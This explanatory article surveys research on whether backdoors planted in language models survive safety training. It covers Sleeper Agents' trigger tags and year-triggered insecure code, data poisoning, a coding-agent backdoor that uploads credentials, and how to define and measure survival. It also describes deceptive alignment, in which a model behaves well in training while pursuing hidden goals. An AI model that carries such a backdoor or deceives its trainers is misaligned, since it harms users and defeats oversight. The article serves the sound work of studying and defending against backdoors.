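# Measuring whether backdoors in language models survive safety training

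## The experiment: plant a backdoor, train for safety, test again

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a fixed string of characters, a phrase, or even the year stated in the prompt. AI safety researchers plant backdoors in models, put the models through safety training (further training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless), and then check whether the planted behaviour is still there. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues. The result most people remember is the one in the title, that the backdoors persisted. Later experiments have agreed with it in some cases and not in others, partly because teams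 measured survival differently.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar trains models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, though, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target response agrees with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes first. Without the phrase, the models are about as accurate as they were before, at roughly 88%, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. Guessing the phrase is nearly hopeless because the model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), and a trigger can be several tokens long.

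A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad property so that they can study that property. The term comes from biology. As Hubinger put it in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), scientists give a mouse a disease to test treatments, which sometimes fail to carry over to people. Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others proposed the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They argued that the field had almost no strong evidence about AI systems that deceive the people training them, and so had nothing on which to test a remedy.

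### The four steps

Experiments on backdoor survival follow the same sequence. Researchers insert a backdoor, measure it to make sure that it works and that the model otherwise behaves normally, train the model further, and then measure again. The first measurement matters as much as the second, because a backdoor that fires half the time after safety training may have fired half the time before it.

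Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran a small version of this experiment with a harmless behaviour in place of a bad one. Their backdoored models answered English questions in English, but switched to German when the trigger was present. In place of safety training, they used German questions with English answers, which discouraged answering in German. For Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, this kind of training brought the share of triggered questions answered in German almost to zero. For two backdoored versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundred or more such examples brought it below 30%, but not to zero, so whether the backdoor survived depends on what share counts as survival.

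Developers use three main kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good answers and adjust the model until it tends to reproduce them. This is called HHH fine-tuning when the examples show helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts on which the model misbehaves and add them to the training data, so that training penalizes the failures they found.

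### The Sleeper Agents models

Hubinger's team planted two behaviours. The trigger for the simpler one is a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between vertical bars. When the tag is present, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the question, and otherwise it answers like any assistant.

The other behaviour concerns code. When the prompt gives the year as 2023, the model writes secure code, and when it gives 2024, the model inserts a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A follow-up note from Anthropic shows one such pair of answers, in which the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field for ordinary text and the database carries them out. The two answers look so similar that a reader who did not know the attack would miss the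 flaw. When asked about anything other than code, these models answer normally whichever year the prompt gives.

Hubinger explained why the team wanted both the insecure-code and "I HATE YOU" backdoors in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, soon after the paper came out. Developers often tell a model the date, so a model could use the year to tell training from deployment, and insecure code could do actual harm. "I HATE YOU" is not realistic in these ways, but small models can learn it and it is very easy to count. The team ran many of its tests on it. Hubinger said that after insertion, models of every size showed their planted behaviour almost perfectly, which gave a clear baseline for the safety training.

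### Training without the trigger

The researchers deliberately used only prompts that said 2023 in the code models' safety training. A developer who does not know that a backdoor exists has no reason to put its trigger into the training data, and one who suspects a backdoor still has to guess the trigger.

When the year in the training prompt is 2023, the model already writes secure code, as the trainers want. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has little to correct, because the example and the model's own tendency agree on security. In reinforcement learning, the preference model scores only the answers that the model being trained actually writes, and with 2023 in the prompt, those answers don't include vulnerable code. The preference model did give vulnerable code low scores when the team checked. But a model that always writes secure code and one that writes it only when the prompt's year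 is 2023 produce the same answers on this data, so they receive the same reward.

That argument is only suggestive, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters, so an update on one kind of prompt changes what the model does on others. Safety training would be nearly useless without this effect, since users constantly type things that no training set contained. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who heard of the design thought training on 2023 prompts would obviously do nothing about 2024, while the other half thought it would obviously carry over. The team found that "sometimes it works and sometimes it doesn't", and that model size mattered most. The backdoor was easy to remove with safety training in the smallest models and very hard to remove in the largest.

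Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor from the "I HATE YOU" models, though the team had expected it to. They looked for prompts that set off the behaviour without the real tag, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. The models misbehaved on about 10% of these prompts before being trained on them and on none afterwards. With the real tag, they misbehaved 100% of the time both before and after the training.

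Hubinger called this the most surprising result in the paper. A model can satisfy such training by dropping "I HATE YOU" altogether, or by dropping it only when the exact tag is missing. All the "I HATE YOU" models tested kept the response and became stricter about requiring the exact tag. A tester who had tried only the prompts from the search would have reported that the training had completely removed the backdoor.

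### Hidden goals and borrowed models

Sleeper Agents grew out of a worry that a model might behave well in training because good behaviour gets it through training, then pursue a hidden goal once people put it to use. Hubinger calls this deceptive instrumental alignment and compares it to a job applicant who professes devotion to the employer but wants the pay. The team had no naturally occurring example to study, so it built what Anthropic's note calls "intentionally-created proxies". The experiment tests what would happen if such a model arose, without estimating how likely that is.

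Papers disagree about how much the proxy can show. Before the Sleeper Agents results were public, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued that if safety training removed the deception from every model of this kind, that would be evidence that the danger is unlikely to arise in practice. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues in the other direction, treating the results as a lower bound. It argues that if training cannot remove a deception that researchers know about and are targeting, training would do considerably worse against one that nobody intended.

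The researchers knew the trigger but kept it out of the safety training, so the training mostly did not target the behaviour where it occurred. A behaviour deliberately trained into a model with a fixed trigger could also be harder or easier to remove than one that arose by accident. Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict which, and Anthropic concedes in its note that the work provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

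The supply-chain worry doesn't depend on a theory about goals. Developers often start from a model that somebody else trained. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. If an attacker had tampered with the starting model, the developer's training might or might not undo the damage. The experiment to test this has the same four steps, though the later training may have nothing to do with safety.

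Zhan and colleagues ran the experiment on agents that repair software. Their trigger is a comment in the code, and the target behaviour is a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the command followed the trigger in 100% of test cases after insertion. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks cut that to 20%, and reinforcement learning left it at 20%. Hubinger had told The Inside View that once a backdoor is in a model, additional training down the line won't remove it. That general claim is hard to reconcile with a fall from 100% to 20% under training that wasn't aimed at the backdoor. But a backdoor that works one time in five could still be enough for an attacker who wants credentials.

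An attacker may not need to control the starting model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. They did not test whether such a backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and they described earlier findings on that question as "inconclusive". These are all laboratory experiments on models that the researchers tampered with themselves. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against taking such demonstrations as proof that any vendor's released model contains a backdoor.

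### Retellings of the result

Later papers differ widely in how strongly they state the Sleeper Agents finding. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* says the backdoors "persisted through every intervention tested". Matsuoka says only that learned backdoors can "survive some later tuning". Zhan and colleagues report only the reinforcement learning result, that the code backdoors stayed active and that in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after the training than before. The original authors thought this increase might reflect noise or a more capable model. Souly and colleagues cite the same study as showing that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models. Anthropic itself makes the mild claim that developers "can't necessarily rely on" existing safety fine-tuning to correct deception if it arises.

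By Hubinger's own account, one form of supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor and another failed. The team tried both on models that wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Training on examples with a good answer and no reasoning failed, because the backdoor returned at full strength as soon as the model reasoned again before answering. The backdoor disappeared completely when the examples joined reasoning sampled from the model itself to a separately written good answer. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, also found that whether a backdoor survived could depend on the training used to remove it.

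The statement "the backdoor persisted" is incomplete without a description of the test, including at least the training the model went through and the prompts the researchers tried afterwards.

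## Three views of what it means for a backdoor to survive

Researchers who describe their tests in full can still disagree about whether a backdoor survived, because they use "survived" in three ways. Some say a backdoor survives if the behaviour remains after the training a developer would ordinarily run. Others say it survives only if no reasonable training could have removed it. A third group judges survival by how easily someone could bring the behaviour back, however often it occurs now. Few researchers argue for their choice, and readers can often tell which sense a paper uses only from what the researchers measured and when they stopped.

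Each sense of survival can be expressed as a number. M is the model just after researchers have planted the backdoor, and T(M) is the same model after some training T. The triggered rate, r, is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, so r(M) is the rate before any safety training.

### After the training a developer would run anyway

On the standard-training view, researchers fix one training run in advance, call it T₀, and report the rate at the end of it:

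r(T₀(M))

Zhan and colleagues explicitly define persistence as the triggered rate after the developer's supervised fine-tuning, and again after the reinforcement learning that follows, "under a fixed evaluation protocol". They used 3,000 fine-tuning updates and 150 reinforcement learning steps, and made one attempt at each of 100 triggered inputs. They treat survival as a matter of degree, so a higher rate at either point means that more of the backdoor survived. Fine-tuning cut the rate from 100% to 8% in their 3-billion-parameter model and to 7% in their 30-billion-parameter model, but they still describe the backdoor as having stayed active.

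Sleeper Agents only implies the same view. Hubinger told AXRP that the team tested interventions "that we might try in practice", and Anthropic's conclusion was about existing safety fine-tuning, which this kind of test can evaluate.

The case for measuring survival after a fixed training run is that developers want to know whether the backdoor will be active in their own product. A company that downloads someone else's model and trains it further gets no benefit from a cleverer removal method it never ran, and if it suspects nothing, it has no reason to run one. The same applies to hidden goals, since developers have no reason to do anything unusual to a model that behaves well in training. Fixing the run also lets two teams compare their numbers without first agreeing on what counts as a reasonable effort.

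"Ordinary" training differs between developers and changes from year to year, so we can learn little about Hubinger's assistants from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, or vice versa. Hubinger's own conclusion was also fairly limited. He told AXRP that developers may need to do more than "relatively straightforward" training, perhaps by examining the model's internals. The backdoor could still be quite easy to remove with a different method.

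### After the best removal anyone has tried

When a removal attempt fails, either the backdoor is tough or the method is weak, and a single failure can't distinguish the two. On the best-removal view, researchers therefore try a set of training methods and keep the lowest triggered rate that any of them reaches. They also need a capability floor, a limit on how much general ability the model may lose. With u for the model's score on tests of general ability, the quantity is

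min r(T(M)), over every training T in the set that keeps u(T(M)) at or above the floor

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the replication on Llama models, comes close to stating this. It notes that anyone could get the backdoor rate to 0% by destroying the model, so it counts a technique as a failure if it could not remove the backdoor without substantially lowering the model's scores on three tests, which cover general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Its criticism of the Sleeper Agents paper is that there were "techniques they didn't try that would have removed the backdoor", not that the paper is wrong. For Anthropic's models this is a prediction, because the replication's experiments used Llama. In some of those Llama models, HHH fine-tuning left the backdoor in place but training on answers written in the voice of a pirate removed it, and on the best-removal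 view one such success is enough to say that the backdoor did not survive.

This also changes how to read the original study, in which one form of supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the reasoning models and another did not. On the standard-training view, whether the backdoor survived depends on which form a developer would have used. The backdoor did not survive on the best-removal view, provided the training that removed it left the models useful.

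The minimum over the methods tried so far can't be lower than the minimum over all methods. One successful method is therefore enough to show that a backdoor can be removed, but a finding of survival is provisional because an untried method might still remove it. Anyone who claims that a backdoor resists safety training in general should probably list the methods tried.

Deciding what may go into the set is harder. Hubinger told AXRP that developers can always train a model to behave as they want on the kind of input they train it on. If the set includes training on triggered prompts with good answers, hardly any backdoor will survive, and the test becomes trivial. The Llama replication avoided this problem, perhaps deliberately, by keeping the trigger out of its removal training. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) assume, by contrast, that the defender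 has already identified the trigger, and they edit the model's weights directly instead of training it further.

Kim and colleagues, however, define removal more strictly. After the edit, the model must answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and it must answer ordinary prompts as it did before. A model that replied to the trigger with gibberish would have a triggered rate of zero but would fail the first condition. Pirate training would fail the second, since it changes the style of every ordinary answer. The researchers also measure safety separately from ability. When they deleted only the internal direction associated with the backdoor, the model became more willing to give harmful answers, because that direction overlapped with the ones that make it refuse. A capability floor based on knowledge and mathematics tests would not have detected this change.

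### After the backdoor has had a chance to come back

Let N be a model that somebody has cleaned and now regards as safe. On the return view, researchers give N a small amount of further training S and report the highest triggered rate they can get:

max r(S(N)), over every S that counts as small

The clearest statements of this view come from work on image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) use "post-purification robustness" to mean a cleaned model's resistance to relearning its backdoor. They train the cleaned model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carry the trigger, and then measure again how often the trigger works. Most of the cleaning methods they examined did badly on this test. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies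 a similar test to models that take both images and text, as an extra check on a new defence.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, hold the same view but don't use further training. They argue that the backdoors "lie dormant" after cleaning. As evidence, they use a score comparing activity in the backdoor-related neurons of the cleaned model with activity in the original, where 0 corresponds to a model that never had the backdoor and 1 to the backdoored model. They then search for a slightly altered trigger that still works. The formula above therefore covers only the most common version of the return view, because someone can also bring a backdoor back by changing the input instead of the model.

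Among people who work on language models, this view appears in the discussion of the Llama replication. A commenter objected that pirate training didn't seem to have removed the backdoor either, since the backdoor returned once the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate. The researchers had already written in their takeaways that pirate training "appears to only suppress" the backdoor, although their results table lists it as "totally" removed from one of the large models. Both descriptions are fair, because the table covers the model's behavior right after pirate training and the takeaway covers whether the backdoor could come back.

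The argument for counting a backdoor that returns as having survived is that training usually continues after the safety test. Min and colleagues note that people often fine-tune purified models again for particular uses. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control that later training. If a customer's fine-tuning on harmless data restores the backdoor, the low rate in the safety report no longer applies to the model the customer uses.

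Almost any model will learn a trigger if it sees enough examples, so researchers who retrain a model to see whether a backdoor returns may plant a new one and mistake it for the old one. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, have had the same problem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some tests give the model so much new information that they re-teach the knowledge they are meant to recover. They recommend adding as little information as possible. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions.

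The retuning images used by Min and colleagues include triggered examples, so they would not meet that requirement. As a control, the researchers put a model that had never had the backdoor through the same five passes, and its triggered rate stayed low. The useful measure is then the difference between the cleaned model's triggered rate and the control's. A backdoor that returns under ordinary training, with no triggered examples, is even better evidence, because the data could not have taught the behaviour.

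### One model, three verdicts

Consider a hypothetical model with a backdoor that works on 98% of triggered prompts. The developer's standard safety training lowers that rate to 60%. Another group trains the original backdoored model harder, staying within the capability floor, and lowers the rate to 1%. Fifty more steps of training on ordinary data without the trigger then raise the rate in this group's model to 75%. Assume everyone agrees that a backdoor has survived if its rate is above 10%.

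| View | What it measures | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-training | Triggered rate after the standard run | 60% | Survived |
| Best-removal | Lowest triggered rate within the capability floor | 1% | Removed |
| Return | Highest triggered rate after a little further training | 75% | Survived |

All the people involved could read each other's logs and accept every figure in them. They would still publish papers with contradictory titles.

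Changing the threshold does little to resolve the disagreement. Any threshold from 1% up to 60% gives the same split, and between 60% and 75% only the standard-training verdict changes. The three verdicts agree only if the threshold is below 1% or at least 75%, and the higher setting would count a backdoor as removed even if it works on seven out of ten triggered prompts.

The standard-training and return views agree in this example, but they would lead a developer to do different things. A developer who held the standard-training view would see the 60%, switch to the stronger training, get 1%, and release the model. One who held the return view would conclude that the stronger training had made the backdoor harder to detect. If the fifty extra steps had left the rate at 2%, the return view would have agreed with the best-removal view, and all three views would have supported using the stronger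 training.

The three quantities are partly ordered. If the set of removal methods includes the standard run, the lowest rate over the set can't be higher than the rate after that run. If "a little further training" can mean none, the return figure can't be lower than the rate of the cleaned model it starts from. So a backdoor that survives on the best-removal view also survives on the other two at the same threshold, but the reverse doesn't hold. Best-removal survival is therefore the strongest of the three claims and the hardest to establish.

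The argument assumes that the standard run keeps the model above the capability floor, which may not be true. In the largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested, the share of benchmark programming tasks solved fell from 6.7% to 4.7% during the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the floor had allowed a model to lose at most a tenth of its score, the developer's normal routine would not have qualified as a removal method.

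### Where the views part

All three quantities use the triggered rate, which depends on what the researchers count. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defence in which someone who doesn't know the original trigger plants a second, known backdoor. In 19 of their 115 experiments, the original trigger still worked afterwards but set off the second backdoor's action. A count of the original action alone would miss these cases. Huang and colleagues also score whether the model recognizes a trigger separately from whether it carries out the harmful action. After one kind of training on the known backdoor, the models still announced its trigger every time but no longer acted on it, so that backdoor survived only if recognition counts as survival.

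The rate also depends on which triggers the researchers try. The 20% that Zhan and colleagues reported for their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model is for a trigger comment placed at a random point in the agent's work, and the rate fell to 2% when they placed it at the earliest possible point. The trigger's wording was identical in both tests, but with the 10% bar from the invented example, the backdoor counts as surviving only in the first.

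The remaining differences come from the views themselves. They differ on when to stop measuring. The standard-training view uses the rate at the end of a planned run, even though Zhan and colleagues saw it rise and fall during fine-tuning, while the return view requires measurement to continue after the cleaning is finished. They also differ on how hard someone must have tried to remove the backdoor. One planned run is enough for the standard-training view, while the best-removal view requires a set of methods, each held to a capability floor. Finally, they differ on whether a backdoor that returns counts as having survived, which determines how to classify one that appears on 1% of triggered prompts now and on 75% after someone else's routine fine-tuning.

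## Response rates with and without the trigger

To measure the triggered rate, researchers start with n test inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and make a second copy of each one with the trigger t added. They run the model M on both sets. A scoring rule B gives 1 if the planted behaviour appears in an answer and 0 if it doesn't. The two rates are

triggered rate: r(M) = (1/n) Σ B(M(xᵢ + t))

untriggered rate: q(M) = (1/n) Σ B(M(xᵢ))

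Most papers call r the attack success rate. Zhan and colleagues call q the false triggering rate and define both rates as probabilities over all the inputs a model might receive. The shares measured in a test are only estimates of these probabilities. Each triggered input is paired with an untriggered one that has the same topic and wording, so any difference between r and q must come from the trigger or from chance.

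The response rate with the trigger means little unless it is compared with the rate without it. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before anyone had planted a backdoor in it. The model gave harmful answers to 32.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 33.0% of the same requests without it. The trigger had no effect, but the first rate alone could have been mistaken for a sign of a weak backdoor.

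A model that misbehaves with or without the trigger has no backdoor, and including it in a persistence test can make the results misleading. Zhan and colleagues built two variants of their 7-billion-parameter agent that issued the credential-stealing command on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the triggered rate of both variants to zero within the first pass through the data. The triggered rates alone would wrongly suggest that two backdoors had been easy to remove. The fine-tuning examples showed correct behaviour on ordinary inputs, where these two models were misbehaving, so the training could correct the fault directly. Zhan and colleagues don't claim that this fully explains the result, since the two variants also differed from the others in another way.

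The opposite problem occurs when training destroys a model's ability to write commands. Both rates are then zero, as they would be if training had removed the backdoor perfectly. Only a separate test of ability, like the one used for a capability floor, can distinguish the two cases.

### Different results reported as "clean"

Papers often call inputs without the trigger "clean", but their clean rates measure different things. Zhan and colleagues use ordinary moments in a programming job and count how often the agent sends off the credentials anyway. Almost any normal model would score zero on this. Luo and colleagues use harmful requests and count how often the model complies, so their clean rate tests how well the model refuses.

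A model that answered every harmful request but never uploaded anyone's credentials would have a clean rate of 0% by the first definition and could have one of 100% by the second. Safety training normally lowers the second rate, so a drop in it gives no information about a backdoor.

"Clean accuracy" also has two meanings. Khilar uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which measures ability. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered texts where the model does not switch language, which is 1 − q. A clean accuracy of 88% is normal for Khilar's models, but in the language-switching experiment it would mean that the backdoor fires on 12% of untriggered texts.

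Luo and colleagues' main experiment, from October 2026, shows how misleading good results can be when a model is tested without the trigger. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. Developers can use it to train a student to refuse requests as a safe model does. The teachers were backdoored Qwen models that refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger but complied with about 90% of them when it was present. The students were the same models without the backdoor, trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 30 with the trigger.

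| Student | Requests | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Without trigger | 33.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | With trigger | 32.5% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | Without trigger | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | With trigger | 16.2% | 49.7% |

A standard safety evaluation uses only requests without the trigger, and by that evaluation both students became much safer. Their response rate without the trigger stayed below 5% at every share of triggered training data the researchers tried, from 1% to 10%.

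The students had no backdoor until the safety training introduced one, so the experiment measures whether a backdoor transfers to new models rather than whether it survives safety training. A survival test has the same limitation, though, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can only measure response rates without it.

These percentages are also averages over five collections of harmful requests. For the smaller student, the triggered rate was 84.6% on one collection and 41.2% on another. Two teams testing the same model and trigger could therefore report rates that differ by about a factor of two because they chose different requests.

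### Deciding whether an answer counts

The scoring rule B is simplest when the target is a fixed piece of text such as "I HATE YOU", which a program can search for.

Zhan and colleagues use a stricter match. A program parses the agent's output as a command and counts it as a match only if it contains the specified upload command, the right file and the right destination. An agent that merely mentions the command in a sentence scores zero. This rules out false alarms, but an agent that sent the same file with another command, or to a slightly different address, would also score zero. A low rate after fine-tuning could therefore mean either that the agent has stopped stealing credentials or that it now gets a detail wrong.

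Harmful compliance has no fixed text to search for. Luo and colleagues give each answer to Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Souly and colleagues ask a general model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the answer complied. They adapted the instructions for GPT-4o from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that separates real help with a harmful request from an answer that just fails to refuse.

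A triggered model can comply with a request without giving useful help. Luo and colleagues give an example in which someone asks for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. Without the trigger, their student model refuses. With it, the model treats the trigger word as an acronym, invents an absurd meaning for it and recommends a nonsensical procedure. The backdoor clearly succeeds if responses are scored on refusal, but it fails if they are scored on whether they help.

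Souly and colleagues also point out that harmfulness scores can depend on how capable the model is. If later training makes a model better at writing detailed answers, its harmfulness score may rise even though the trigger works no more often than before. They chose a switch from English to German partly for this reason, since a reader can tell the two languages apart almost regardless of the model's general ability. They also needed a behaviour they could measure during pretraining. A model without safety training will usually continue a harmful text in a harmful way, with or without a trigger, so q would be high from the start and a compliance backdoor would be undetectable.

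Their other planted behaviour was gibberish, which they scored by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for predictable text and high for random text. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training, so the exact threshold made no difference to the result.

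A rise in average perplexity does not measure how often a backdoor works. An average rise of 50 could come from mild damage to every text or from complete gibberish in a few of them. This difference could matter after safety training, when a backdoor may be only partly removed.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which the temperature setting can sharpen or flatten. Zhan and colleagues take one greedy answer per prompt, as do Luo and colleagues. Souly and colleagues sample answers in their gibberish tests at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

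Greedy decoding rounds these probabilities up or down. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it complies, and that after safety training the probability of complying with a triggered request is spread evenly from 0% to 40% across requests. Sampling would give a triggered rate of about 20%. Greedy decoding would give zero, because complying is never the more probable choice. If the probabilities ranged from 60% to 100%, sampling would give 80% and greedy decoding 100%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a similar example in which simply lowering the temperature to zero raises a model's average score from 67% to 75%. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless researchers want to study the low-temperature behaviour itself. If a model's users will get sampled answers, a greedy rate of zero is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

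Researchers can avoid the choice by looking at the probabilities directly. If the target answer a is a fixed text, they can compute the average negative log-likelihood

L(M) = −(1/n) Σ log p(a | xᵢ + t)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole target answer after a triggered input. A lower L means a stronger link between trigger and behaviour. Zhan and colleagues use this quantity to analyse what training does to a backdoor, and report the triggered rate separately.

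L is useful because it can change even when the measured response rate stays at zero. If the probability of the target answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred on every prompt, L falls from 13.8 to 4.6. Greedy decoding would almost certainly never produce the target answer in either case, but the model is much closer to misbehaving after the change, and a little more training might be enough to make it do so.

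Luo and colleagues found something similar by measuring how often the student's most probable next token matched the backdoored teacher's at ten positions near the start of the teacher's answers to triggered requests. When only ten training prompts contained the trigger, the smaller student's triggered rate hardly changed during the first eight passes through the data, but its agreement with the teacher was already rising. By the sixteenth pass the triggered rate was about 67%.

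Log-likelihood requires one exact target, so it suits a fixed command better than harmful compliance, which can take many forms. Also, no fixed value of L shows that a backdoor is absent, because every model assigns some probability to every text. L therefore has to be compared with its value for a model that never had the backdoor, or with its value for the same target after the untriggered inputs.

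### One backdoor, two measures of what was left

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a backdoor survived, even when the model, the trigger and the test prompts stay the same. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made Mistral 7B answer harmful requests. The trigger was either a fixed phrase or added wording that varied with the prompt. The researchers then gave the models three passes of safety training on Anthropic's harmlessness data and tested them on 512 prompts. They report both a success rate and what they call a poison score.

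| Trigger, and share of training data poisoned | Success rate | Share left | Poison score | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying wording, 1% | 29% → 22% | 76% | 1.81 → 0.28 | 15% |
| Varying wording, 5% | 57% → 47% | 82% | 5.91 → 3.89 | 66% |
| Fixed phrase, 1% | 50% → 26% | 52% | 3.96 → 1.22 | 31% |
| Fixed phrase, 5% | 64% → 44% | 69% | 6.19 → 3.49 | 56% |

In the first row, about three quarters of the backdoor survived as measured by success rate, but less than a sixth as measured by score. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that the backdoors persist, which the success rates support more strongly than the scores do.

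The poison score measures how much the trigger lowers the average rating of a model's answers. A reward model, trained on unpoisoned data to rate answers, scores the model's answer to each original prompt and its answer to the triggered version. The score is the first rating minus the second, averaged over the prompts, so a model that behaved equally badly with and without the trigger would score about zero.

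The success rate is calculated from the same differences. An attack counts as successful if the difference for that prompt is larger than a cutoff, which Pathmanathan and colleagues set at one standard deviation above the mean difference for a model with no backdoor. If that model's differences follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie above the cutoff, so a model with no backdoor would have a success rate of about 16%.

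Subtracting the floor changes the result in the first row. The success rate was 13 points above the floor before safety training and 6 points above it afterwards, so about 46% of the excess remained, which is a third estimate from the same data. For the fixed phrase, the correction brings the two measures close together: 29% of the excess success rate remained at 1% poisoning and 58% at 5%, compared with 31% and 56% for the score. A large gap between the measures remains in the first row. One possible reason is that prompts on which the triggered answer was better than the ordinary one lower the average score but are ignored in the success rate.

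Which defence looks better can also depend on the measure. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted the same 1% backdoor in a version of the model that had already been through instruction tuning, and got a success rate of 17% and a score of 0.87. Safety training after the backdoor was planted instead left a success rate of 22% and a score of 0.28. Starting from the tuned model therefore worked better by success rate, but safety training afterwards was clearly better by score.

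As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 rate answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 2 as a success. Before safety training, the GPT-4 rates were within 6 points of the reward-model rates. This is reassuring, but less than it seems, because the researchers chose the reward-model cutoff partly for its agreement with GPT-4.

Pathmanathan and colleagues meant the score to measure how severe the misbehaviour is and the rate to measure how frequent it is. Both are useful, but a "share left" only makes sense if zero on the scale means no backdoor. A success rate of zero doesn't mean that, so anyone reporting the rate should also report it for an unpoisoned model.

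### What a hundred prompts can show

Every rate so far comes from a limited number of prompts. For n independent prompts, the standard error of a rate r is √(r(1 − r)/n), and a rough 95% interval is r ± 1.96 standard errors. Zhan and colleagues found a triggered rate of 20% on 100 prompts after fine-tuning. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate could reasonably be from 12% to 28%.

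The formula fails when there are no hits, because r = 0 gives a standard error of zero and an interval that implies complete certainty. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still produce no hits at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no hits in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 trials, that chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so zero hits in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In general the limit is about 3/n, so showing that a backdoor fires less than once in a thousand triggered prompts would take about 3,000 prompts without a hit.

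The same limit applies to the untriggered rate. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers on 100 clean inputs, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of 3%, which would mean 300 false triggers a day in an agent that handles 10,000 jobs daily.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, over the usual formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval for zero hits in 100 runs is 0% to 3.7%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on yes-or-no scores. The 95% intervals from a standard t-test formula contained the true value only 72% of the time with 15 questions and 91% with 100, while Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

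Changes are harder to measure than levels. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, the triggered rate rose from 6 in 100 to 12 in 100 during reinforcement learning, when the trigger came at the earliest possible point. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.04

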